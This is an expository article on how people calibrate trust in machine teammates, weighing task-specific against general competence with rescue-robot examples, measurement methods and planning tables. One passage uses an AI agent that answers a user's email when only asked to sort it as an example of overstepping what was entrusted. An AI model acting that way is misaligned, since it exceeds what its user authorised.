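# Task-Specific and General Competence as Grounds for Trusting Machine Teammates

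## What it means to trust a machine with a task

Trust in automation is a research topic in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. The research took shape in the 1980s, when researchers began to ask why operators left some processes to automatic controllers and resumed manual control of others. It now also covers robots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Much of it concerns how far to rely on a machine when working beside it. A person deciding this can consider how well the machine has done the same job before, how capable it is in general, and who else is doing what around it. These considerations often support the same decision, but when they conflict, people disagree about which should count most.

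### Trust, reliance and competence

Most of the field uses a definition that Lee and See proposed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because people don't need to trust a machine if they can foresee its every output, and trust is hardly relevant if a failure would do no harm.

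Trust in this sense is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. A person relies on a machine when they accept its output or leave a task to it, whether or not they say they trust it. In the model Lee and See take from social psychology, beliefs about the machine lead to an attitude, then an intention, and then an act. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than the job is worth. People can also rely on a machine without trusting it much. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either.

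A machine's competence is how well it performs, which can be stated as a success rate on one task or as an average over many. People can overestimate or underestimate it. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. This is misuse, relying on automation more than its performance warrants. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, an example of disuse, or failing to use automation that would help.

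Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, trust between people presupposes good will or a sense of commitment in the trusted party, and a machine has neither. The argument may well be right about the concept, but people still take this attitude towards machines. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not to say the same of the moon. The dispute changes little about the question of competence, because a reader who sides with the philosophers can take "trust" to mean the expectation that a machine will do well and still ask what ought to ground that expectation.

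### Teammates and tools

Most pilots readily hand the aircraft to an autopilot, but they would probably balk if a commander replaced their wingman with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use this contrast to separate tools from teammates. An autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas relying on the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will help at the right moment. They list five requirements for a team of humans and autonomous machines: the machine must have enough agency to act as a teammate, it must communicate, its messages must let the human understand what it intends, the two must share an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths, and each must depend on the other's work.

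The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, sets a less demanding standard. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently with the other members. The committee thinks the word "teammate" doesn't imply that the AI is humanlike or that people lose any control, and that a human working with an animal may be a better model than two humans working together. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, requires a common goal, interdependent work, and at least one autonomous agent with its own role. All these accounts include some autonomy, mutual dependence, and shared goals.

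Users do not always see their machines as teammates. Lyons and colleagues report that when workers were asked about technologies they considered intelligent, about a third called them teammates. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human–AI teaming, people tend to regard AI as a subordinate.

The distinction matters for trust. A tool usually does one thing in one setting, so its record at that task is almost its whole record. A teammate may have several jobs and do some better than others. Its partners depend on it for some of their own work, which suffers if they misjudge how well it does any of those jobs.

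### Truster, trusted party and object

A full statement of trust has three parts: a truster, a trusted party, and an object, which is what the truster counts on that party to do. "The crew trusts this robot to map a smoke-filled building" includes all three. "People trust AI" leaves out the object and doesn't specify which people or which AI.

The truster, the trusted party and the object of trust can each be narrow or broad. The truster may be one firefighter, a crew or the public. The trusted party may be a single sensor, a whole robot, every robot of that model, or AI in general. The object may be one task under stated conditions, a family of related tasks, or no particular task. These vary independently, so a person can trust one familiar robot with almost anything, or trust any translation software, but only to translate.

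Everett and colleagues ask, "Trust which AI to do what?", and cite a global survey of 48,340 people. Almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI or AI for human resources. Lee and See describe similar variation within one machine, where a person's trust can focus on the entire system, a function, a sub-function or a single mode of operation. *Task-specific trust* is trust that a machine will succeed at a named task under stated conditions, while *general trust* is trust in a machine as a whole, with no particular task in mind.

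### Calibration, resolution and specificity

More trust is not always better. To judge whether a person has the right amount, Lee and See use three standards.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual competence. Overtrust exceeds that competence and leads to misuse, while undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it and leads to disuse. They graph the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking the points where the two match. Overtrust lies above the line and undertrust below it.

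Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a machine's competence. It is good when a range of capability corresponds to an equal range of trust, and poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. Someone with poor resolution may rank a good machine above a bad one and still trust the two almost equally.

Specificity, which the graph does not show, is about what exactly a person trusts. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust follows the competence of particular functions. A driver with high functional specificity might trust a car to keep its lane but not to park, while a driver with low functional specificity trusts or distrusts the car as a whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a new context. When it is low, trust reflects only long-run capability.

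Lee and See favour high specificity of both kinds because it makes trust more likely to match what a given part of the machine can do at a given moment. But someone who judges every function and condition separately needs evidence about each, and Lee and See concede that high functional specificity may require specific information at every level of detail.

### A worked example

Imagine a robot that searches damaged buildings alongside a human crew. It has three jobs, and the crew sends it on two kinds of mission.

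| Job | Success rate | Share of jobs, search mission | Share of jobs, clearance mission | Error if trust is 91% for every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping rooms | 98% | 50% | 20% | 7 points too low |
| Spotting survivors | 90% | 40% | 20% | 1 point too high |
| Moving debris | 60% | 10% | 60% | 31 points too high |
| All jobs together | | 91% success | about 74% success | |

The overall success rate is the sum of the three rates, each multiplied by that job's share of the work. This gives 0.5 × 98 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 91% on the search mission and 0.2 × 98 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 73.6% on the clearance mission. The robot is the same on both missions, but its overall reliability depends on the mix of tasks, so a figure from one mix does not apply to another.

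A crew member who has seen many search missions might trust the robot at 91% for everything. She then overtrusts it on debris by 31 points and on survivors by 1, and undertrusts it on mapping by 7. Weighted by each job's share of the search mission, these errors cancel out: 0.5 × (−7) + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 0. Her trust is perfectly calibrated to the robot's overall rate even though it is wrong for all three jobs, because it lacks functional specificity. A colleague who trusts the robot at 93% for mapping, 91% for survivors and 88% for debris does distinguish between the jobs, but this trust has poor resolution because it varies by only 5 points while the robot's competence varies by 38. If smoke cut the robot's mapping rate to 70% and the crew went on trusting it at 98%, their trust would lack temporal specificity.

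Such errors matter once they guide action. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods, reports that experiments by the human-factors researchers Lee and Moray found that operators rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Suppose the crew member can map rooms correctly by hand 95% of the time and clear debris 80% of the time. If her trust in the robot is fixed at 91% for both jobs, she keeps the mapping, which the robot would do 3 points better (disuse), and hands over the debris, which it does 20 points worse (misuse).

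Even exact estimates for each job would not settle what the crew should do. The National Academies committee cites conflicting results on whether calibrated trust improves joint performance. It also notes that it can be appropriate to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, because this frees the person for something more important. A paramedic with a casualty to treat may be right to leave the debris to a robot that succeeds 60% of the time.

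The mix of cases also affects how people's trust is scored. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge the predictions of an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Each participant received one of five introductions to the system and then saw one of five sets of 15 cases, which differed in their mix of correct predictions and errors. They scored calibration as the distance between a person's judgements and the system's performance on the cases that person had seen. The set of cases explained substantially more of the variation in these scores than the introduction did. Part of that may come from the scoring method, since the system's performance also differed between sets. But people who work with machines also see only a sample of what the machine does, and they seldom choose that sample.

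### Performance, process and purpose

The rescue example uses only success rates. Lee and See call this kind of evidence *performance*, meaning what the machine does now and has done before. They tie performance to the task and the situation because it means reaching particular goals. They also name two other bases of trust. *Process* is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. For the rescue robot, the log of debris it has moved is evidence of performance. Knowing that its gripper slips on wet concrete might be evidence about process, and knowing that its makers designed it for mapping and added the arm later is evidence about purpose.

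These bases support trust of different breadths. A log of successes supports trust in the logged task. Lee and See write that when trust is based on process, it shifts from specific actions to the agent itself, since the person is crediting the machine with lasting qualities. People also reason from one basis to another. They see good performance, infer sound inner workings, and expect good performance elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about general competence is over whether that last step is safe. Such reasoning has a potential benefit, because in the research that Lee and See review, trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis and stable when it has several.

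Trust depends on more than competence, and a success rate does not show whether a system is honest. Everett and colleagues stress that people also judge AI systems on moral grounds, such as sincerity, and that a highly capable system can still be deceptive.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from what people report or do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists thirty methods, a few of them physiological, and three kinds matter most here.

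General questionnaires measure trust in the system as a whole. Muir's work in the 1980s, which helped found the field, was the basis for a four-item scale on which operators rate a machine's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Muir and Moray later used a single rating of trust on a 100-point scale. The most common published instrument is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, with statements such as "The system is reliable," which a respondent can agree or disagree with without thinking of a particular task.

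Other questions specify the function or task. Lee and Moray asked operators how much they trusted the automatic controller of a steam pump. One scale in the review by Everett and colleagues has a sentence with blanks for the machine and for what it is "competent and effective in". In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks and rate their trust from 1 to 5 after each. Average trust dropped most sharply, to 3.10, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor.

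The third approach is to observe how often people accept a recommendation, hand over a task, step in or double-check. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for instance, measures whether a user adopts the AI's output or acts independently. Such records are easy to collect and hard to fake, but they show reliance, which can differ from trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that a busy operator may rely on a machine because they have no attention to spare, that people become more self-reliant when risk is high, and that reported trust and behaviour do not match perfectly. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although they are different ideas.

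The choice among these methods can bias a study towards one answer. A general questionnaire yields one score per person and machine, so a study that uses nothing else cannot detect task-specific trust. Questions after every task have the opposite bias, because asking people about five tasks separately encourages them to distinguish between the tasks. Their answers can also reflect more than the machine's competence. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the low rating for email to the action being irreversible and visible to others, and students regretted actions the agent took without a preview even when they rated the result a success. Observed reliance always concerns a particular task, so it appears task-specific, but a researcher who averages it over a session turns it into a general score.

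Whether trust counts as calibrated also depends on which success rate researchers compare it with. The crew member who trusts the rescue robot at 91% is well calibrated if they use its overall success rate, but badly overtrusts it if they use its record on debris. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to improve trust calibration and concluded that the way researchers measure it often limits what one can infer about whether an intervention works.

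### Three positions

On the task-specific view, the crew should trust such a robot with each job as far as its record at that job, under similar conditions, warrants. On the general view, they should trust it according to its competence across jobs, which can guide them even when a job is new or the robot's record at it is short. On the ecological view, their trust should rest on the whole arrangement in which the robot works. "Ecology" here has the sociologist's sense of a set of actors, a set of tasks and the relations that tie the actors to the tasks.

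## The case for trusting a machine task by task

The crew in the rescue example gives its robot specific tasks, such as mapping a room or moving a slab, and the result depends on how well the robot does that task in that place. Supporters of the task-specific view therefore want trust to have high functional specificity, because success at mapping may have no bearing on how well the robot's arm works.

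### Trust as a three-place relation

Part of the case comes from the philosophy of trust between people. Philosophers call "A trusts B to do X" a three-place relation and "A trusts B" a two-place relation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, most philosophers who write about trust treat the three-place form as basic. In their view, general trust in someone grows out of many cases of trusting them with particular things.

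In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier describes trust as a relation in which "A trusts B with valued thing C". B could harm C, and usually has some discretion, within limits, in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions, because he took on more than the parents entrusted to him. An AI agent asked to sort a user's email makes the same mistake if it also answers some of it, even if the answers are good.

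Other theories also limit trust to particular matters or tasks. Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, that A trusts B when A thinks B's wish to continue their relationship gives B reason to take A's interests seriously "in the relevant matter". Katherine Hawley describes trust as a relation between two people and a task, and requires the trusted person to have a commitment to the task. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on the colleague, but on Hawley's account you don't trust them to feed you, because they never committed to doing so.

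Not everyone agrees that the three-place form of trust is the most basic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love and friendship, which hardly anyone analyses as loving or befriending someone *for* something. Baier herself admits that her scheme distorts some cases, where it is hard to find a C. These are serious objections to a theory of all human trust, but they have less force against advice for a rescue crew, which has no reason to trust its robot as an infant trusts its mother.

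A bigger difficulty is that the three-place analysis specifies what trust is about but not what evidence should support it. A patient may trust a surgeon to perform one particular operation because the surgeon is excellent at surgery in general. The task-specific view also requires that competence vary so much between tasks that success at one is a poor guide to success at another. This is a claim about surgeons or machines, so analyzing the word "trust" cannot establish it.

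### Ability, willingness and outside conditions

Computer scientists needed a more detailed account because they wanted programs to decide when to delegate to one another. *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) describes trust as a bet that rests on specific beliefs and goals. ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act autonomously and may depend on each other.) Two of these beliefs are that the trusted party can do the task and that it will do it. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) builds on this model and adds that outside opportunities and interference can affect both beliefs.

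In the quantified form of the model, the degree to which X trusts Y with a task τ is

trust(X, Y, τ) = f(opportunity(τ), ability(τ), willingness(τ)).

Each term on the right is the strength of X's belief about Y for that task, and none represents how good Y is overall. The function f may take various forms as long as it preserves order, so that a stronger belief in Y's ability, for instance, never lowers trust. X trusts Y with the task when the result exceeds a threshold.

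Suppose that f simply multiplies the three numbers. The crew rates one robot at 0.9 for its ability to lift a beam, 1 for willingness, because its software will certainly attempt the lift, and 0.5 for opportunity, because the corridor may be too narrow for it to turn. The result is 0.45. A second robot has the same software and a clear corridor but a weak arm, so the crew rates it at 0.45 for ability and 1 for the other two, which also gives 0.45. From this single probability of success, the crew could not tell that they can help the first robot by widening the corridor but should probably send a different machine in place of the second.

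In a widely used 1995 model from organisational psychology, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman similarly define ability as the skills that give someone influence "within some specific domain", a definition that Centeio Jorge and colleagues adopt. The model's other two components are benevolence, which is good will towards the truster, and integrity, which is adherence to principles the truster accepts; neither definition mentions a domain. An honest colleague will plausibly be honest about the next job too, so even this model leaves some room for general trust.

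Willingness can depend on the details of a task, however. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, give the example of a person who is willing to carry a light box alone but not with a robot's help, and who welcomes the robot when the box is heavy. Willingness also affects performance, so a poor record at a task doesn't always mean poor ability. In the experiment behind *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, 54 people collected supermarket products in an online game alongside simple artificial agents, and the researchers looked for behaviour an agent could use to judge its human partner. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity had some influence on how trustworthy people were, but the main influences were their strategy in the game and what they thought worth the effort.

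In *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, a related group at Delft University of Technology (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from tasks to settings. They doubt that one model of trust fits every situation, and propose describing each task by whether it is physical or cognitive, what it should produce, how much work it takes, how urgent it is and how much harm a failure could do. They also describe the team, including how long it will last. In urban search and rescue, a teammate may have to make moral decisions, so integrity matters, whereas on an assembly line ability may be all that matters. The taxonomy still needs testing, and the chapter is about machines judging people, but the reasoning applies equally to people judging machines.

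### Interdependence and Trust Analysis

Interdependence and Trust Analysis is a table for planning a team, based on these ideas. It extends an older table by Johnson and colleagues, which lists the capacities each task requires and which teammate has them. The newer version covers competence more directly and adds willingness and external factors. Centeio Jorge and colleagues explain it with the example of a person and a kitchen robot making fries.

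The user begins by breaking the job into "atomic" tasks, here washing, peeling, chopping and frying. The user stops dividing when it is clear what it would mean for the human, the machine or both together to do each task. For every task, the user then answers yes or no to whether each of these three possible performers can do it, will do it, and is allowed to by external factors. A single "no" rules that performer out. In the example, the robot isn't allowed to hold a knife, and the person doesn't know how to fry, is afraid of burns, and refuses to peel potatoes alone.

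| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peeling | No, unwilling | Yes | Yes |
| Chopping | Yes | No, not allowed a knife | No, not allowed a knife |
| Frying | No, unable and unwilling | Yes | No, human unable and unwilling |

From these answers, a set of rules determines which of five arrangements are feasible: the human alone, the human with the machine's support, the machine alone, the machine with the human's support, or a joint effort that needs both. The user then picks one of these for each task. The method doesn't rank the feasible arrangements, because the best choice may depend on workload, time or values, which the table leaves out.

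The robot in the chopping row may be an excellent chopper, and a high rating for general kitchen competence would be accurate, but that rating wouldn't show that the robot still shouldn't do the chopping. One participant in the evaluation liked being able to explain that an AI system is able and willing to do something but that people can't currently let it.

That evaluation was small. In two paired interviews, four researchers tried an early version with 24 cells to fill in for each task, and found it overwhelming. The designers cut it to three questions about three performers, and inferred the supporting roles from the answers. They gave this version to an online focus group of two firefighters and three researchers, who had twenty minutes to plan a search of a burning building with a robot that, in reality, a firefighter steers from a tablet. Four of the five thought the table would help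 with planning. Three raised the problem of choosing between feasible arrangements, two wanted answers other than yes and no, and one would not use it in a fast-changing situation. These are opinions about a planning tool, and the evaluation did not measure whether teams that use the table perform better or trust their machines more accurately.

Dividing work this way is usually called *allocation of function*, and a study with simulated agents shows why total scores across functions can mislead. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) rates four agents in a maze on four functions, from 0 (cannot do it) to 3 (can do it without help). The "collector" and "neutral" agents both total 9, but the collector scores 3 for gathering tokens and 1 for helping teammates, while the neutral agent scores 0 and 3. Someone choosing by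 total score would have no reason to prefer either agent, and might send the neutral one for tokens it can't collect. The researchers assumed these scores, so the example illustrates the argument but isn't evidence that real machines are this uneven.

### What counts as one task

The focus group had more trouble with the definitions than with the judgements. Participants disagreed about whether a firefighter who steers the robot by remote control is moving it, whether the two are moving it jointly, or whether one is supporting the other. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting the task further, into deciding on the next movement and physically changing position. Both teammates can decide on the movement, but only the robot is in the building to carry it out.

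A machine's success rate also depends on how narrowly the task is defined, which gives critics of the task-specific view one of their best arguments. Suppose the rescue robot has succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts to move debris, including 45 of 50 with timber and 15 of 50 with concrete. Four of the concrete slabs were wet, and it moved three of them. The crew now faces another wet concrete slab. The robot's success rate is 60% for debris, 30% for concrete and 75% for wet concrete, and all three figures are correct. The narrowest description fits the slab best, but with only four attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the reference class problem.

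Defenders can reply that it makes sense to split a task where the difference affects success and the crew can recognise it in time to act. The distinction between timber and concrete passes both tests. The colour of the debris presumably fails the first, and a hidden crack inside a slab may fail the second. This reply rules out most silly task descriptions, but to apply it the crew has to know what affects success. With only four wet slabs to go on, they would do better to ask an engineer how the gripper holds a wet surface. The objection therefore still holds in a limited form. A record alone doesn't settle which task it is a record of, so people who trust task by task also need some knowledge of how the machine works.

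### Competence under stated conditions

Makers of automated vehicles deal with this problem by publishing in advance a driving system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which they designed it to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight, in dry weather and below a certain speed. SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation, and only the highest, full automation, has no such limits.

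By specifying an operational design domain, a car company promises that its driving system will work competently under stated conditions. The company, not the car, makes the kind of commitment Hawley requires, and a driver who uses the system inside the domain has grounds for complaint if it fails. Outside the domain, the driver has no such promise to rely on, even if the system has a long record of safe motorway driving. One weakness of this arrangement is that the promise doesn't show how well the system performs inside its domain, so someone still has to check. Another is that drivers must notice when they are leaving the domain, which is easy at a motorway exit but harder when drizzle turns into rain.

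Experienced operators draw such boundaries themselves. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied British railway signallers who work with Automated Route Setting, a system that uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. Signallers can let it run, set a route before it does, or switch it off for part of the track. The 21 signallers in the study worked at four signalling centres and had at least five years' experience with the system. A researcher observed them in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, recording what they were doing every five seconds. The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system.

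All the signallers agreed that the system performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well when services are disrupted. Their answers to the statement "I trust ARS" were neutral overall, which doesn't show that they held firm and opposite opinions about the two conditions. Nearly all of them left the system on during the sessions, and they intervened for 9% of the time on average.

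This partly supports the task-specific view. It shows that skilled users distinguish between conditions without a table to prompt them, although the questionnaire had separate questions about normal and disturbed running. The researchers did not compare the ratings with the system's actual performance, so the study doesn't show that the users were right. Only three sessions involved more than minor problems, so it also doesn't show that signallers take over more often during disruption.

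It is awkward for this view that Balfe and colleagues found no significant difference in competence ratings between the signallers who intervened most and those who intervened least. The signallers who intervened less reported more overall trust and a better understanding of how the system works and why it makes its decisions. They were also more likely to feel certain that it would cope even where they had no particular reason to expect it to, which is close to general trust. The comparison involved 13 people. With 19 statements and three such comparisons, chance alone would produce about three significant differences, and the researchers found nine. The lack of a difference in competence ratings is also unsurprising for normal running, where everybody agreed. Still, the signallers' use of the system was related to their opinion of it as a whole, and their judgements of it in each condition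 did not explain why some intervened more than others.

### Nobody can test everything

A crew that wants to be 95% confident that a robot fails at a job less than once in 100 attempts needs to see around 300 trials without a failure, because a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1% would still achieve this about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For ten jobs, each in ten sets of conditions, the crew would need about 30,000 flawless trials. Centeio Jorge and colleagues face the same difficulty with their table. They assume that its users know enough to fill in every cell, and the table cannot show how sure those users are. To handle changing contexts, they suggest writing the context into the task, as in "holding a knife when a human is around", but each added context makes the table longer.

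The usual reply is that a crew needs evidence only about the jobs it plans to hand over, and only under the conditions in the machine's operational design domain. The crew can also run more trials when the stakes are higher, with hundreds for lifting a beam above a casualty and perhaps a dozen for carrying equipment. Knowing how a machine works can reduce the number further. An engineer who knows that a gripper works by friction doesn't need to test it on every rough, dry surface.

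This seems a good answer for a machine with a few fixed jobs, like the rescue robot or the route-setting system. It is much weaker for a general-purpose AI agent, where the objection still stands because users can describe new tasks in ordinary language at any time. They can't list the tasks in advance, so they can't decide which ones to test.

### Tasks without a record

Trusting a machine task by task is hardest when the machine has never done the task, because the crew has no record to go on. Refusing to trust it is often right when a failure could kill someone, but as a general rule this would prevent the machine from ever building a record. The crew can start with a supervised, low-stakes trial, but it still has to judge which machines deserve one, and in an emergency there may be no time for a trial.

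Another option is to estimate success at a new task using only the robot's records on its component tasks. Suppose the crew wants the robot to map a room, find a survivor in it and clear the debris around them, a sequence it has never attempted. Its success rates for the parts are 98%, 90% and 60%. If failures at the three parts are independent, it should complete the whole sequence 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 53% of the time. If they are not, the figure must still lie between 48% and 60%. This estimate is useful, but it holds only if the robot does each part as well within the sequence as it did separately, and clearing debris beside an injured person is unlikely to be the same task as clearing an empty corridor.

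In their chapter on context, Centeio Jorge and colleagues describe two more ways to judge a teammate without a long history. In temporary or urgent teamwork, people form *swift trust* from second-hand information, first impressions and their own readiness to trust, then adjust it as they watch the other party work. A more systematic method is to compare a teammate's capabilities with the task's requirements. If the robot can lift 80 kilograms and see in the dark, and the new job requires no more than that, the crew has some reason to expect success.

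All these methods except outright refusal and the supervised trial use evidence from outside the new task, and capability matching comes close to assessing what the machine can do in general. The objection therefore defeats the strict view that only a machine's record at the same task should count. A more moderate view remains defensible, in which trust is still trust to do a particular task, and a long record at that task under similar conditions outweighs evidence from elsewhere. That other evidence matters more as the record gets shorter. Defenders of this view have to say how much the other evidence should count, and one way is partial pooling, a statistical method that combines a task's own record with the machine's average over other tasks.

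## The case for trusting a machine's general competence

Supporters of the general view think a machine's performance on other tasks should often count heavily. They accept that a crew hands over one job at a time, but they think the crew's wider knowledge of the machine is better evidence about the next attempt than a short record at that job. Some of their arguments draw on trust between people, and others on how people build and use machines.

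### Trusting someone, and trusting them to do something

A teenager might leave her diary on the desk simply because she trusts her parents, without asking herself whether they will read it. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, uses cases like this to argue against the majority view that three-place trust, "X trusts Y to do something", is the most basic form. He thinks two-place trust, "X trusts Y", and one-place trust, "X is trusting" (an attitude towards people in general), are more basic. On his view, when X trusts Y to do a particular thing, the basic explanation is that X trusts Y, or just that X is trusting.

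Part of his evidence is linguistic. "X trusts Y" can't mean that X trusts Y to do everything, because there is always something X wouldn't trust Y with. It can't stand for a fixed list of tasks either, since no particular task has to be on the list. It does imply that X trusts Y to do something, but trusting Y with one thing doesn't imply any wider trust.

Faulkner also considers a car owner who doesn't trust her mechanic to deliver her mail. She doesn't distrust him, because mail isn't his job. If she stops trusting the mechanic himself, she does distrust him, because she no longer presumes that his quotes are honest. Domenicucci and Holton likewise observe that nobody talks of distrusting someone *to do* something.

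Of his arguments, the one about trustworthiness applies best to machines. Suppose X has a disastrous plan and asks to borrow Y's car for it. Y sees what would happen and refuses. Y hasn't done what X was counting on, but has acted as a trustworthy person should. Similarly, suppose a crew orders its robot to lift a beam, and the robot stops because the beam is holding up the ceiling. The robot has let down a crew member who trusted it only to lift the beam, but not one who trusted it to do whatever the situation called for. Most people would prefer to work with a machine that deserves this second kind of trust.

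Even so, the philosophical argument only modestly supports the claim that trust should follow general *competence*. In Faulkner's account, trusting someone means presuming their goodwill. The diary is safe because the parents are decent people, not because they are competent. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people can trust artificial agents, but only if those agents have wills. Defenders of the three-place view can also explain two-place trust in their own terms. For Katherine Hawley, it is reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that people rarely trust anyone completely, and that a trusting relationship requires optimism about the other person's competence in at least one area, not in all of them.

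In *Trust within Limits* (2018), D'Cruz takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the basic form of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D", where a domain is wider than a single task but does not cover everything. On this account, a crew could trust its robot to navigate, even on routes it has never travelled, without trusting it to move debris.

Research on automation describes a counterpart to one-place trust, a predisposition to trust machines in general that is stronger in some people than in others. According to Lee and See, work on relationships between people suggests that such a predisposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship develops. A predisposition to trust machines need not make people careless. In one experiment Lee and See review, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about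 automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

### Roles and mechanisms

Most people who drive across a bridge trust its engineers without knowing who they are. Lee and See explain that this trust comes from the education and regulation behind the profession rather than the ability of the particular engineer. Organisational researchers call this role-based trust. It is reasonable when the role is hard to enter, the training works and someone holds the people in the role to account. It allows strangers to cooperate before they have seen each other work.

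Certification can give people similar role-based grounds for trusting a machine. Aviation authorities certify an autopilot before airlines use it, so a pilot new to the aircraft has grounds for trust on the first flight. But role-based trust is general only in that it covers every qualified engineer, including those whose record the truster doesn't know. It doesn't extend to tasks outside the role. A patient who trusts a surgeon to operate has no reason to take the surgeon's advice on investments. An autopilot's certificate likewise covers only flying under stated conditions, much like an operational design domain. A general-purpose AI agent's role has no such limits, so users can't tell from the role alone which tasks they shouldn't give it.

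People can also come to trust a machine generally through *process*, by inferring from its good performance that it works soundly and will do well elsewhere. In Shoshana Zuboff's field study of industrial workers, trust in new technology began with trial and error, progressed to understanding how the technology operated, and ended in faith. Lee and See add that trust is likely to suffer when such inferences conflict with what people observe. For example, a crew that expects a robot's gripper to hold any rough surface should reconsider when the gripper drops a dry brick.

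Trust in a machine's general competence is most useful in situations that no procedure covers. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance in such situations when the machine is also too complex to understand fully. Both conditions hold much of the time for general-purpose AI agents. Someone who knows how an agent has done on other work has at least a starting point for deciding whether to rely on it for a task it hasn't been tested on.

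### One cause behind many results

The strongest argument for looking beyond a machine's record on the task at hand is that the same mechanism is often used for several tasks. When two results share a cause, one is evidence about the other.

Suppose a robot uses the same camera to map rooms and to spot survivors, and there is a 10% chance that a recent knock has damaged it. With an undamaged camera, the robot maps a room correctly 98% of the time and spots a survivor 90% of the time. With a damaged one, those rates fall to 50% and 40%. Before the mission, the crew should expect the robot to spot a survivor 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% of the time.

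The robot then maps its first room incorrectly. The probability of a damaged camera and a mapping failure was 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and that of an undamaged camera and a failure was 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The chance that the camera is damaged is now 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74%, and the estimate for spotting survivors drops from 85% to 53%, although the robot hasn't missed anyone yet. If it had mapped the room correctly, the estimate would have risen only to 87%. A failure is much more informative than a success because an undamaged camera rarely produces one.

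If the arm works without the camera, neither result changes the estimate for moving debris. The argument therefore supports extending trust only to tasks whose results share a cause. An AI agent may use one model to write emails, plan journeys and edit code, so a tendency to lose track of long instructions could damage all three. A weakness in arithmetic might affect only some of them. Using the same model for several tasks doesn't guarantee that it will be similarly good at them, so how closely its abilities are related has to be measured.

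D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), describes another way one failure can matter elsewhere. Someone may distrust an electrician with wiring without yet distrusting him with plumbing. But if the electrician offered to do wiring that was beyond him, he may not know the limits of his own competence, and then his word about the plumbing is less reliable too. By the same reasoning, a robot that attempts an impossible lift without warning the crew has shown a fault in its arm or its planning, and also in its warnings, which the crew may depend on in every job.

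### How much the other tasks should count

Partial pooling turns these arguments into an estimate. It requires the machine's average success rate on other tasks, *m*, and the standard deviation of its success rates across those tasks, τ. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

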